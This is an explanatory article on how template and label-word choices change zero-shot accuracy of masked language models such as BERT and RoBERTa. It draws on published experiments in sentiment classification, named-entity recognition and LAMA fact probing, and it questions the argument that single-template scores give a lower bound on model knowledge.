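# How prompt wording changes zero-shot results from masked language models, and what that means for measuring their abilities

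## How a masked language model classifies text without training examples

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Google's BERT, from 2018, made the design popular. Such a model can classify text without any labelled examples if someone writes the task as a sentence with a blank. For example, adding "It was ___." after a film review and checking whether "good" or "bad" is more probable in the blank gives a crude sentiment classifier. Researchers have used this method, called zero-shot classification, to get a classifier with little effort and to test what a model learned in training.

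This method is a weak test of ability because the score depends on how the prompt is worded. Changing between two wordings that look equally sensible to a person can move the same model's accuracy on the same reviews from well above chance to roughly chance. Accuracy measured with one wording may therefore understate or overstate what a model can do, or rank two models in the wrong order. Most experiments on this problem date from 2019 to 2023 and use models that are tiny by 2026 standards, but people still use these models. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) reports that the BERT family accounts for most model downloads from the Hugging Face Hub, a large public repository, and that the most popular are older models, namely BERT itself and its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3.

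### Training on hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with a special token, [MASK], replaces 10% with a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", if "hairy" is picked, the model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]" and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence, but the correct answer is always "hairy". For each picked position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the original token's probability.

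BERT's second training task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source or was picked at random from elsewhere. Neither task paired requests such as "classify this review" with correct responses, so typing such a request into BERT does not produce a classification. The training did teach BERT to predict which words fit a gap in a text, so anyone who wants a classification has to rephrase the task as a gap to fill.

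Filling blanks may work as a way to classify text partly because ordinary text already contains something like the task. People write "The food was good." and then say why. In *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models*, van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by searching a web corpus for sentences that follow phrases such as "was good." or "was bad.", then training RoBERTa on the matches as labelled examples. Average accuracy over twelve datasets was 72.0%, against 63.2% for filling blanks with the same label words. Web text therefore does contain usable examples, but this is only indirect evidence that they explain why filling blanks works. The corpus was not the one RoBERTa learned from, and van de Kar and colleagues point out that the wordings that worked best for searching were not the best for filling blanks.

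Models that write from left to right, such as the GPT series, are instead trained to predict the next word using only the text before it. A user supplies the beginning of a text and the model continues it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a plain-language description of a task and took its continuation, which could be any length, as the answer. BERT normally answers with a single token, but the slot it fills can be anywhere, including before the text. Unlike today's chat assistants, BERT had no further training on instructions and responses, although Clavié and colleagues have since given a newer masked model a version of this training.

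### Template, label words and prompt

Setting up a task requires choosing a template and label words. The template is the fixed wording around the input, including the blank. The label words are the words whose probabilities at the blank stand for the classes. A template and its label words together make a prompt, as Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) use the term in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. Many papers say "pattern" and "verbalizer" instead of "template" and "label words", following Schick and Schütze (2020) in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*.

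For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, Schick and Schütze wrote four templates. Two put the blank before the review ("It was ___." and "Just ___!") and two put it after ("All in all, it was ___." and "In summary, the restaurant is ___."). The label words were the same throughout: "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good", "great". For news articles they used "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech", the last standing for a category whose real name is Science/Tech, because in their scheme each class has to map to a single vocabulary entry. Tasks about pairs of sentences fit too. To test whether two sentences agree, one of their templates gives "Mia likes pie? [MASK], Mia hates pie." and compares "Yes" with "No". (When researchers test a model's recall of facts, any word may be the answer, and there is only a template.)

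Write x for the input, t(x) for the input inside its template, and v(c) for the label word of class c. The decision rule, in the form that van de Kar and colleagues give it, is then

predicted class = argmax over c of p(v(c) | t(x))

or in words, choose the class whose label word has the highest probability at the blank. The probabilities come from the same machinery as in training. The network turns the templated text into a vector at the blank, takes the dot product of that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities that sum to one. Nothing new has to be learned. Schick and Schütze rescale so that the label words alone sum to one, which makes the numbers easier to read and never changes the winner.

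Suppose a review reads "The plot drags." and the template adds "It was [MASK]." Suppose also that the model gives "good" a probability of 0.020 and "bad" 0.015 (invented figures). Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 57% and 43%. The rule picks the more probable word, "good", so the scorer records a positive classification and marks it wrong.

The two probabilities are consistent with several explanations of the error. The network may have no useful association between a dragging plot and a bad film. Or "good" may be the more common word after "It was", and would have scored higher whatever the review said; some scoring methods correct for this. Also, 96.5% of the probability went to neither word, so the most likely filler could have been "slow" or "boring". Most people would accept either as a fair summary of the review, but the result would still have counted as an error under the rule.

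### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

The example is zero-shot because it used no labelled data. Brown and colleagues define the term by the absence of demonstrations, meaning that the input describes the task but includes no solved cases. That definition is a little too loose for measurement, because labels can also influence the choice of prompt. If someone tries twenty templates on a thousand labelled reviews and reports the best result, that result depends a good deal on the labels, even though the model was given no reviews as solved examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made this criticism of researchers who claimed to need only a few examples but tuned their prompts on many more. In the strict sense, zero-shot means using no labels for training, for demonstration or for choosing the prompt.

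In Schick and Schütze's experiments, RoBERTa large with no training examples averaged 69.5% accuracy across their prompts for AG's News, a four-topic news dataset, and reached 79.4% with the best prompt. Identifying the best prompt requires labels, so the average is a better guide to what a person would get by writing one sensible prompt. It is hard to make design decisions without any feedback, so van de Kar and colleagues used two of their twelve datasets during development, even though they wrote all their prompts by intuition, without trying them out.

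Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean giving the model solved examples in its input, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights. With masked models, the term more often means further training on a handful of examples, such as the 16 per class in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues also tried the GPT-3 method on RoBERTa, putting 32 solved examples in the input. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 60.4% on one two-class task but fell from 32.0% to 26.2% on a question-classification task.

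The older way to classify text with BERT is to fine-tune a classification head, which uses no blank or label words. Every input starts with a special token, and the head is a small new layer that converts the network's final vector for that token into one score per class. Training on labelled examples adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together. The classes are only numbers, so the head needs enough examples to learn whether class 1 means "positive" or "sports". When Schick and Schütze fine-tuned a head on ten news articles, it scored 25.0%, the same as guessing among four topics. With a thousand articles, it scored 86.9%. The words in a prompt evidently provide information about the task that ten examples do not.

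### Accuracy, chance level and majority baseline

Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the predicted class matches the human label. It means little without knowing what a strategy that ignores the text would score. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two classes and 25% with four. The majority baseline is the accuracy from always giving the most common answer, and it can be much higher than chance when one class is much more common than the others. On WNLI, a small sentence-pair dataset, always giving the more common of the two answers scored 65.1%. When Devlin and colleagues wrote their paper, every trained system submitted to the public leaderboard had scored lower than that, and they submitted the majority answer for every item. A model with 60% accuracy on WNLI would be above chance but below the majority baseline.

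Gao and colleagues tested one model, RoBERTa-large, under most of these conditions, so their numbers give a sense of scale. The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2, sentences as subjective or objective in Subj, and questions by which of six kinds of answer they call for in TREC. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is a two-way version of the same task.

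| Task | Chance level | Majority baseline | Zero-shot, one prompt | Head fine-tuned on 16 examples per class | Head fine-tuned on full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 95.0 |
| Subj | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| TREC | 16.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 88.8 | 97.4 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 89.8 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 80.9 |

(The majority baseline for MNLI can fall below chance because Gao and colleagues took the most common class from the training data, and it was not quite the most common one in the test data.)

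Gao and colleagues read the zero-shot column as a sign of knowledge already encoded in RoBERTa. That seems right for SST-2, where the model scores 83.6% with no examples, about what it reaches with a new classification head and 32 examples. The RTE score doesn't support that reading because it is below the majority baseline. On Subj, the template "This is [MASK]." with the label words "subjective" and "objective" scored 51.4%, which is near chance, yet fine-tuning the same network on 32 labelled sentences brought it to 90.8%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it the distinction from scratch. The pretrained network probably already separated the two kinds of sentence fairly well, and this prompt failed to bring that out. This is an inference, since fine-tuning does change the weights, but it is a reason to be wary of reading a zero-shot score near chance as a missing ability.

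### What the accuracy belongs to

A cleaner demonstration keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the wording. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) ran a Chinese RoBERTa on short shopping reviews, half positive and half negative, so chance level and majority baseline were both 50%. With the template "[MASK] pleased." (in translation) before each review, and "very" and "not" as label words, accuracy was 73.12%. With "[MASK] good." and the same label words, it was 55.68%. A deliberately nonsensical control, "[MASK] black." with "yellow" and "green" as label words, gave 50.49%.

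Neither of the first two figures is a better measure than the other of how well this model recognises sentiment. Someone who tried only "good" would have reported a model barely better than chance, while someone who tried only "pleased" would have reported a passable classifier, and both would have scored it correctly. Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot tests in general have a related problem: a bare description can leave even a person unsure what form of answer is wanted, which sometimes makes the test "unfairly hard".

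Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score measures, at best, performance on a particular dataset and a particular formulation of the task. A broader claim requires further assumptions, including that performance stays similar under other reasonable formulations. In image recognition, their main case, they find that absolute scores often drop on a rebuilt dataset while the ranking of models mostly stays the same. A template is also one formulation among many, and Lu and colleagues' figures show that the assumption fails for absolute scores within a single dataset. Those figures don't establish whether rankings of language models are more stable.

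In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin say the field has neglected the philosophical question of what it means to say that a model can do something, and what evidence bears on it. The question is difficult for zero-shot tests because a claim such as "this model can recognise sentiment" mentions only the model, while computing its accuracy on a given dataset also requires a prompt and a scoring rule, and changing any of the three can change the result.

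## Sentiment and named entities: the same model under different templates

Van de Kar and colleagues made a broader comparison, in English, than the Chinese shopping-review experiment, which changed one word in one template on one dataset. They used RoBERTa-base (123 million parameters), with its weights unchanged, to label reviews as positive or negative in five datasets: Amazon, Yelp and three sets of film reviews (IMDb, MR and SST-2). Average accuracy was 51.0% with "___ stars:" before the review and "5" and "1" as label words. It rose to 73.1% with "I ___ it." after the review and the label words "love" and "hate", and to 78.1% with "It is ___." and the label words "good" and "bad". The majority baseline averaged 50.2%.

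With the "stars" prompt, the scores on IMDb, MR and SST-2 equal the majority baseline to one decimal place. RoBERTa probably gave nearly every review the same label. If so, the 51.0% mostly reflects how probable "5" and "1" are before the word "stars", regardless of the review, and is poor evidence of whether RoBERTa can tell positive reviews from negative ones.

Van de Kar and colleagues conclude that changing the template has an even larger effect than changing the label words. Their results don't quite support this, because the three prompts differ in both. The "stars" prompt also puts the blank before the review instead of after it, and its negative version, "1 stars:", is ungrammatical. Any of these differences could account for part of the 27-point spread. Some of the confounding is hard to avoid, since "It is love" would make no sense as a verdict on a film.

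Changing only the label words, with the template fixed at "It is ___.", also changed accuracy. Averaged over datasets, accuracy was 78.1% with "good" and "bad", 82.3% with either "great" and "awful" or "awesome" and "terrible", and 83.1% with "incredible" and "horrible". That spread of five points is modest, but the difference was larger on MR, where replacing "good" and "bad" with "great" and "awful" raised accuracy from 71.1% to 80.8%.

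Averaging the probabilities of all four words for each class gave 81.7%. Van de Kar and colleagues describe this as roughly matching the best pair. It is also almost exactly the mean of the four separate results, 81.5%. Combining words helped here mainly by avoiding reliance on "good" and "bad", the pair most people would try first and the worst of the four.

Label words mattered much more for topics. On AG News, with the template "It is about ___.", one word per class gave 34.0% accuracy, not far above the 25% chance level. Using six words per class, such as "football" and "tennis" alongside "sports", gave 54.6%.

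### What the averages over twelve tasks compare

The full comparison also includes three topic datasets and four in which the model classifies how two sentences relate. The figures are average accuracies, and the majority baseline over all twelve datasets is about 39%.

| Method | Sentiment (5 datasets) | Topic (3) | Sentence pairs (4) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, one label word per class | 78.1 | 32.9 | 47.5 | 56.6 |
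| Prompting, several label words per class | 81.7 | 46.6 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| Mining | 87.4 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the full training sets | 94.2 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 |

The 89.3% in the last row shows what RoBERTa-base can learn from a large number of labels. That row describes a different set of weights, produced by three passes through each dataset's labelled examples. This training can teach the network things it did not know, including how a particular dataset's annotators distinguished "neutral" from "contradiction". The 33-point gap between the first and last rows therefore combines knowledge that a single prompt failed to elicit with knowledge that the network gained in training, and the two can't be separated using the table.

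On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, zero-shot prompting with one label word per class scored 50.8%, against a majority baseline of 50.5%, and full fine-tuning scored 92.6%. These scores don't show how much of the ability the model had before fine-tuning, because a model with most of it and a model with almost none could both produce them.

Only the first two rows come from the model without fine-tuning, so the 6.6-point difference between them is the only one in the table caused purely by the prompt. The mining row also comes from a fine-tuned model, although no person labelled its training examples.

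### Mining labelled examples from web text

Mining, the web-search method mentioned earlier, uses a template and label words as a search query. For sentiment, van de Kar and colleagues searched about a tenth of C4, a large collection of web pages, for sentences with "is" or "was" followed by a label word. They took the next sentence as the example and gave it that word's class. They left out the sentence containing the label word so that a model couldn't learn to label the examples just by spotting that word. They kept at most 40,000 examples per class, balanced across the label words.

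An optional second step filters the mined sentences. RoBERTa classifies each one by ordinary zero-shot prompting. Among the sentences where its answer differs from the mined label, the procedure discards the 10% on which the model is most confident. Finally, the procedure adds a new classification head to RoBERTa and fine-tunes the model for 5,000 steps on the remaining examples.

The mined labels are rough. Van de Kar and colleagues read 20 of the sentiment examples and found weak or neutral sentiment in 40% of them. Still, the examples accounted for most of the method's accuracy, which was 85.4% on sentiment and 71.5% on topics without the cleaning step. When the researchers instead cleaned the data with a classifier trained on real labels, topic accuracy reached 85.5%. This suggests that noise was the main limit on topic accuracy, though that version is no longer zero-shot. On sentence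 pairs, mining barely improved on prompting with several label words.

### Does the training text explain which prompts work?

Van de Kar and colleagues suggest that the success of mining partly explains why prompting works. On their account, a prompt works when similar wording occurs in the training text, because the model has in effect been trained on the task there. They also note, as a reservation, that the two methods favour different wordings. Comparing the methods' sentiment averages shows where they differ.

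| Label words and template | Prompting | Mining, without cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1, "stars" | 51.0 | 72.1 |
| love / hate, "I ___" | 73.1 | 85.5 |
| good / bad, "is ___" | 78.1 | 72.0 |
| great / awful, "is ___" | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| awesome / terrible, "is ___" | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| incredible / horrible, "is ___" | 83.1 | 87.3 |

The methods agree on the four pairs that share a template, with "incredible" and "horrible" first in both columns and "good" and "bad" last. That fits the explanation, but stronger words might also suit both methods for reasons unrelated to what RoBERTa read in training. People call things "good" when they have mixed feelings about them, but they rarely use "incredible" that way.

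The agreement breaks down when the template changes. A classifier trained on text after "5 star" or "1 star" scored 72.1%, yet the corresponding prompt scored about the same as a constant answer, so having usable text on the web is not enough to make a prompt work. The explanation could still be right. RoBERTa's training data may have held fewer star ratings than C4 does. Reviewers also seldom write "5 stars:" with a colon, while the search accepted any sentence in which a word beginning with "star" followed the number. Both possibilities are reasonable, but they make the explanation hard to test on RoBERTa, whose original training data is not public.

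Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, avoided this problem by studying models whose training text they could search, including BERT. The models had to complete facts, such as the country in "Paris is the capital of [MASK]". The researchers compared BERT's answers to the same fact in two wordings, one that occurred word for word in the training text and one that did not. They estimated that an exact match in the training text made BERT-base about 3 percentage points more likely to give the answer found there, and BERT-large about 4. Both models were also more likely to give the answer that most often accompanied the template, regardless of subject. This effect was larger, at about 12 points for BERT-base and 9 for BERT-large.

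These estimates come from existing data, so they depend on the researchers having accounted for every other influence. The matching was also strict, and a difference of one comma was enough to rule out a match. Still, the estimates suggest that remembering whole sentences explains less than associating a template with its usual fillers. For sentiment, the equivalent would be that "good" often follows "It was" regardless of the topic. Part of the sensitivity to templates would then come from a bias towards certain answers, learned from the training text, rather than from practice at the task.

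Han and Tsvetkov (2022), in *ORCA*, looked for the training text that contributed to BERT-large's performance on IMDb reviews with the template "It was [MASK]." and the answer words "good" and "bad". They selected 2,000 masked words from a 0.5% sample of BERT's training text, choosing words for which training would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the labelled reviews. Training the model a little further on these words raised accuracy from 73.5% to 84.3%, while training on 2,000 random examples lowered it slightly.

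The selected examples only partly resemble the film-review task. More than half of the masked words were "good" or "bad", which fits the idea that the model had practice at the task. But about two thirds of the examples came from novels, and on an automatic measure of similarity, the surrounding text was mostly no closer to the reviews than random text was. In one example, the masked word is the "good" in a remark that a sloppy system is good enough for bacteria. The model seems to have benefited more from predicting "good" and "bad" in varied contexts than from seeing text that resembled the template followed by a review. The selection used the labels of the test reviews, so 84.3% is not a zero-shot score. Some of the gain may also come simply from evening out the probabilities of the two words.

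Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) report in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* that training text can help without resembling the task. They continued BERT's training while controlling which words they hid. Hiding words tied to the task, such as sentiment words, helped most. Hiding only other words still beat no further training, and hiding words at random, as BERT normally does, gave results closer to this second condition than to the first. They measured accuracy after fine-tuning, so the experiment concerns what the network learns in general, not why one template beats another. Still, it is evidence against the idea that task-like blanks are the only source of the ability.

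*Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that models inevitably favour prompts resembling their training text. As evidence, it reports large differences between equivalent templates, such as BERT-large's range of 3.90% to 65.44% on facts about which languages people speak. These differences show that scores are sensitive to wording, but they alone can't confirm the link to the training text, which the paper's causal diagram assumes.

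*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) hypothesizes that prompts work better when their wording is more common in the training data, and uses perplexity (roughly, how unexpected a text is to a model) to estimate how common it is. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested this in *The language of prompting*, using five left-to-right models and 550 prompts that varied in grammar and word choice. Neither perplexity nor word frequency generally predicted accuracy. In prompts about film reviews, replacing "review" with the rarer "appraisal" or "commentary" often helped, and one of the larger models tended to do better with the rarer synonyms on both sentiment datasets. Van de Kar and colleagues' label words fit the same pattern, since "incredible" and "horrible" are surely rarer than "good" and "bad". Small grammatical changes could matter more than word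 frequency or perplexity. Changing "must" to "might" lowered another model's accuracy on SST-2 by 17 points.

More recent work on chat models suggests the opposite, though for a different kind of rewording. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had a model rewrite school maths problems in more common and in rarer words, and kept the versions that three human annotators judged to mean the same. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54% of the problems in more common words and 63.55% in rarer ones. But the instructions for the more common versions also asked for simpler words, so some of the gain may come from easier reading. The word frequencies came from general word counts because the training data was not available.

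Overlap with the actual training text does not seem to predict success on individual questions either. For each item in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, *WinoWhat* (2025) compares the margin between right and wrong answers with the longest run of words the item shares with the training text. The margin had no visible relationship with the length of that run or how often it occurred.

RoBERTa learned whatever it can do without labels from its training text, so the explanation must be right in a broad sense. But none of these experiments turns it into a rule for predicting which of two sensible templates will score higher.

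### Fifteen templates for named entities

An experiment on named entities tests a more intuitive rule, that a template should sound natural. Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and saying what type of thing each one refers to. Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2022), in *TOKEN is a MASK*, did this with BERT and no training examples. A separate grammatical tagger first picks out the proper nouns. For "I will visit Munich next week", the method then adds "Munich is a [MASK]." and checks how probable BERT finds different words in the blank. Each type has a list of label words, such as "city", "country" and "town" for locations and "man", "woman" and "kid" for persons. The method chooses the type whose list contains the most probable word. In this example "city" gets a probability of 0.43, so the method labels Munich as a location.

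Davody and colleagues tested fifteen templates for labelling persons, locations and organisations in two datasets. CoNLL03 consists of news articles, while OntoNotes also covers sources such as broadcasts, telephone conversations and web text. Every template used the same label words, so this is a cleaner test of templates than the sentiment comparison. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of real entities found. In the templates, X stands for the name.

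| Template | CoNLL03 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| A ___ like X. | 63 | 54 |
| Many people consider X to be a ___. | 62 | 56 |
| A ___ like X is often mentioned in conversations. | 62 | 53 |
| X is a ___. | 60 | 57 |
| X is well-known to be a ___. | 60 | 55 |
| X is an example of a ___. | 59 | 56 |
| X is a common ___ known to many people. | 59 | 56 |
| X was a ___. | 57 | 55 |
| X would be a ___. | 57 | 54 |
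| X is an instance of a ___. | 57 | 54 |
| X denotes a ___. | 55 | 54 |
| This ___, X, is worth discussing. | 49 | 50 |
| X a ___. | 47 | 52 |
| There are many ___s but X stands out nevertheless. | 36 | 54 |
| X ___. | 31 | 38 |

Davody and colleagues conclude that the method is robust as long as the template is not too artificial, and that performance depends mainly on naturalness. The first conclusion holds up fairly well. Eleven of the fifteen templates score between 55 and 63 on CoNLL03 and between 53 and 57 on OntoNotes. Changing "is" to "was" lowers the score by only two or three points, and padding the sentence with extra words does little harm.

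Deleting short words lowers scores more. Without "is", the basic template's score drops from 60 to 47 on CoNLL03 and from 57 to 52 on OntoNotes. Without "is a", it drops to 31 and 38. Most of the second drop on CoNLL03 comes from persons, whose F1 falls from 80 to 7, while F1 for locations falls only from 69 to 46. The model could still generally tell what kinds of things names refer to. A likely reason for the drop is that the word right after a person's name is more often a surname or a verb than "man" or "woman", so a category is no longer the expected way to fill the blank.

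Naturalness explains the rest of the table less well. The best template on CoNLL03, "A ___ like X.", is a fragment, and so is "X a ___.", which scores 16 points lower. "This ___, X, is worth discussing." is a complete, grammatical sentence, yet it ranks twelfth on CoNLL03 and next to last on OntoNotes. Davody and colleagues did not have people rate the templates for naturalness, so a reader might call a template unnatural only because it scored badly.

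The template "There are many ___s but X stands out nevertheless." is the hardest case for their account. It scores 36 on CoNLL03 and 54 on OntoNotes, where it is only three points behind the best template, yet the sentence is equally natural in both. The gap again comes from persons, whose F1 is 15 on CoNLL03 and 43 on OntoNotes. The plural ending can't explain the gap either, because its mismatch with label words such as "man" and "woman" is the same in both datasets. Something about the texts or the names in them must interact with the template, but the published scores don't show what it is.

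A template's frequency in the training text doesn't obviously explain the results better than its naturalness does. Many Wikipedia articles begin with "X is a ___", and Wikipedia supplied most of BERT's training text. "A city like Munich" is also an ordinary phrase, though not a sentence, which could explain why that fragment does well. But Davody and colleagues did not count how often any of these wordings occur, and a template's frequency and naturalness both stay the same across test sets, so neither can explain on its own why the template's results change between them.

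Davody and colleagues also used the basic template to compare models on CoNLL03. BERT scored 60, RoBERTa 59, XLNet 49 and GPT-2 36, and they conclude that masked models are better suited to this method than left-to-right ones. That may well be true, but the size of the gaps may depend on the template. Rewording alone moved BERT's score between 31 and 63, a wider range than the spread across the four models, and they did not report the other models' scores on the remaining fourteen templates.

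## Recalling facts: better templates and the lower-bound argument

Tests of fact recall use no label words, so a researcher who rewords the template changes nothing else. Most of this work uses LAMA ("language model analysis"), a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019).

LAMA starts from facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation. They inserted the subject, masked the object ("Dante was born in [MASK].") and counted the answer as correct if the model's most probable word was the stored object. The part of LAMA that later researchers mostly use has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations such as birthplace, employer and official language. Every answer is a single token. BERT-base's accuracy,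 averaged over the 41 relations, was 31.1%. It did much better on capitals (68.0%) than on relations where a subject can have several correct objects (24.7%), such as which countries border a given country.

Petroni and colleagues found that for some relations a different template worked better or worse than their own, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound by finding better templates automatically.

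### Finding and combining templates

Jiang and colleagues used two sources of new templates. The first was Wikipedia. They collected sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words in between, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". When the words expressing the relation came before the subject, as in "The capital of France is Paris", they used a grammatical parser to extract the connecting phrase, which gave "capital of x is y". They kept the 40 most frequent templates per relation. The procedure doesn't check that a sentence states the relation, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can yield frequent but useless templates such as "x, y".

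The other source was back-translation, which paraphrased existing templates. Jiang and colleagues used a translation system to turn a template into seven German versions, and each of those into seven English versions. They then kept the candidates with the highest round-trip probability. For example, "x shares a border with y" can become "x adjoins y".

To decide which templates to use, they gathered a separate set of labelled facts, about 950 per relation, with no overlap with the test. The simplest method picks the template with the highest accuracy on those facts. The most elaborate is an ensemble that gives each candidate answer y a weighted score,

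score(y) = w₁ log p(y | x, t₁) + w₂ log p(y | x, t₂) + …

where x is the subject, the t's are templates, and the weights are positive and sum to one. The procedure fits the weights to make the correct answers on the labelled facts as probable as possible. Because the formula adds logarithms, an answer that one heavily weighted template makes very improbable has little chance of winning.

Jiang and colleagues also report a score that counts a fact as retrieved if at least one template in the collection produces the right answer. They call it the "oracle" because nobody could answer questions this way, since picking the right template for each fact requires knowing the answer. This section calls it the any-template score.

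| Method | BERT-base, by fact | BERT-base, by distinct answer | BERT-large, by fact | BERT-large, by distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 22.0 | 2.2 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Handwritten template | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 25.7 |
| Best single-template method | 34.1 | 22.8 | 39.4 | 28.1 |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 30.7 |
| Any template | 52.6 | 38.0 | 56.1 | 42.2 |

The "by fact" columns show ordinary accuracy. For the "by distinct answer" columns, Jiang and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each answer within a relation and then averaged the results, so "French" counts no more than "Tamil", no matter how many people in the test speak French.

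The improvement is large by the ordinary measure. With its weights unchanged, BERT-base goes from 31.1% to 39.6% when it gets several wordings instead of one. For more than half of the facts, at least one wording in the collection retrieves the answer.

### What a change of wording does

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how small the margin between a right and a wrong answer can be. With the handwritten template "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gives Intel a probability of about 35% and Microsoft, the correct answer, about 11%. With the paraphrase "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft's probability is still about 11%, but it now ranks first because Intel's has dropped to 10%.

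Accuracy counts only the top-ranked word, so it can change when a new template reorders the candidates. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT ranked the correct answer among its first ten words for around 60% of facts. In many of these cases the answer was not ranked first, and a new template could move it there.

Changing a single word in a template can raise accuracy by 10 points or more. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23.2 points. For the country where something originated, changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8 points, and changing it to "is created in" added 10.0. The size of an edit only weakly predicts its effect. Across pairs of templates for the same relation, the correlation between how much the wording differed and how often exactly one of the two produced the right answer was 0.25.

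Almost all of the three-point average gain from better single templates comes from three of the 41 relations. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, list BERT-base's score on each relation with the handwritten templates and with the ones behind the 34.1% figure. Scores rose from 0.6% to 59.8% on religion, from 0.0% to 41.5% on citizenship and from 0.5% to 23.7% on athletes' positions. Of the other 38 relations, 13 improved, 18 got worse and seven stayed the same, and these changes almost exactly cancel out.

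*How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) identified the problem with a handwritten template that scored 0.6% on religion. The template, "x is affiliated with the ___ religion", needs an adjective such as "Islamic", but the answer key has nouns such as "Islam". The citizenship template seems to have the same mistake. "Norwegian" fits the handwritten version, "x is ___ citizen", but the key has "Norway", which fits the replacement, "x is a citizen of ___". In these cases the original score clearly understated what BERT could recall because the question was badly posed, which is a different problem from a model failing to recall a fact when "created" is changed to "made".

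The improvement on athletes' positions is less convincing. Even the better template scores well below the majority baseline of 41.7%, which comes from always answering with the most common position. On the positions that Zhong and colleagues could not predict from other facts in the database, changing "in" to "at" raised accuracy only from 0.0% to 0.2%. The new wording seems mostly to have made BERT name a common position more often.

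### The lower-bound argument

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models know more than earlier results indicated, and that any one template gives only a lower bound. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If a template belongs to a collection, every fact it retrieves is also a fact that some template in the collection retrieves.
2. If a model gives the correct answer with some template, it knows the fact.
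3. Therefore the share of facts that the model knows is at least the any-template score, which is at least the score of any single template.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of the any-template score. It guarantees that 52.6% can't be lower than the result from any one template in the same collection, and it would guarantee this for any model, including one that answered at random. (Ensembles are not covered. Two templates might each put a different wrong answer first and the correct one a close second, and averaging them could then give the correct answer although neither template does.)

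The argument depends entirely on premise 2. Petroni and colleagues make it true by definition, since they say that a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank correctly, but "know" then means very little. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that 72% of LAMA's questions about continents have the answer "Antarctica", because the sample includes many small Antarctic islands. Under Petroni and colleagues' definition, a program that always printed "Antarctica" would know 72% of these facts.

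Petroni and colleagues support the lower-bound reading with an analogy. If a database stores a relation as "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing, but nobody would conclude that the database lacks the information. The analogy applies to BERT's wrong answers but not to its correct ones, because a database queried with the wrong identifier is never right by luck. BERT always ranks some word first, and when the range of plausible answers is limited, that word will sometimes be correct for reasons unrelated to the subject. Petroni and colleagues themselves warn that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts.

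So a correct answer may come from knowledge of the fact, a guess based on the subject's name, or a tendency to give one popular answer. The score is a lower bound on knowledge only if correct answers come from knowledge of the facts.

### Testing the argument on the paper's own figures

The majority baseline scores 22.0%, more than two thirds of the 31.1% that BERT-base scores with handwritten templates. Many of BERT's correct answers could therefore be guesses based on which answers are popular. We can't tell how many from these scores alone, because BERT and the baseline may be right about different facts.

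Counting each distinct answer equally is a better check, since a model that always gives the same answer then scores only 2.2%. BERT-base scores 22.8%, so it is clearly doing much more than repeating the most common answer. But better single templates don't improve this score. The method that raised ordinary accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% leaves it at 22.8%, and the three other single-template methods lower it slightly. On BERT-base, the selected templates seem to have gained about as much on common answers as they lost on rare ones.

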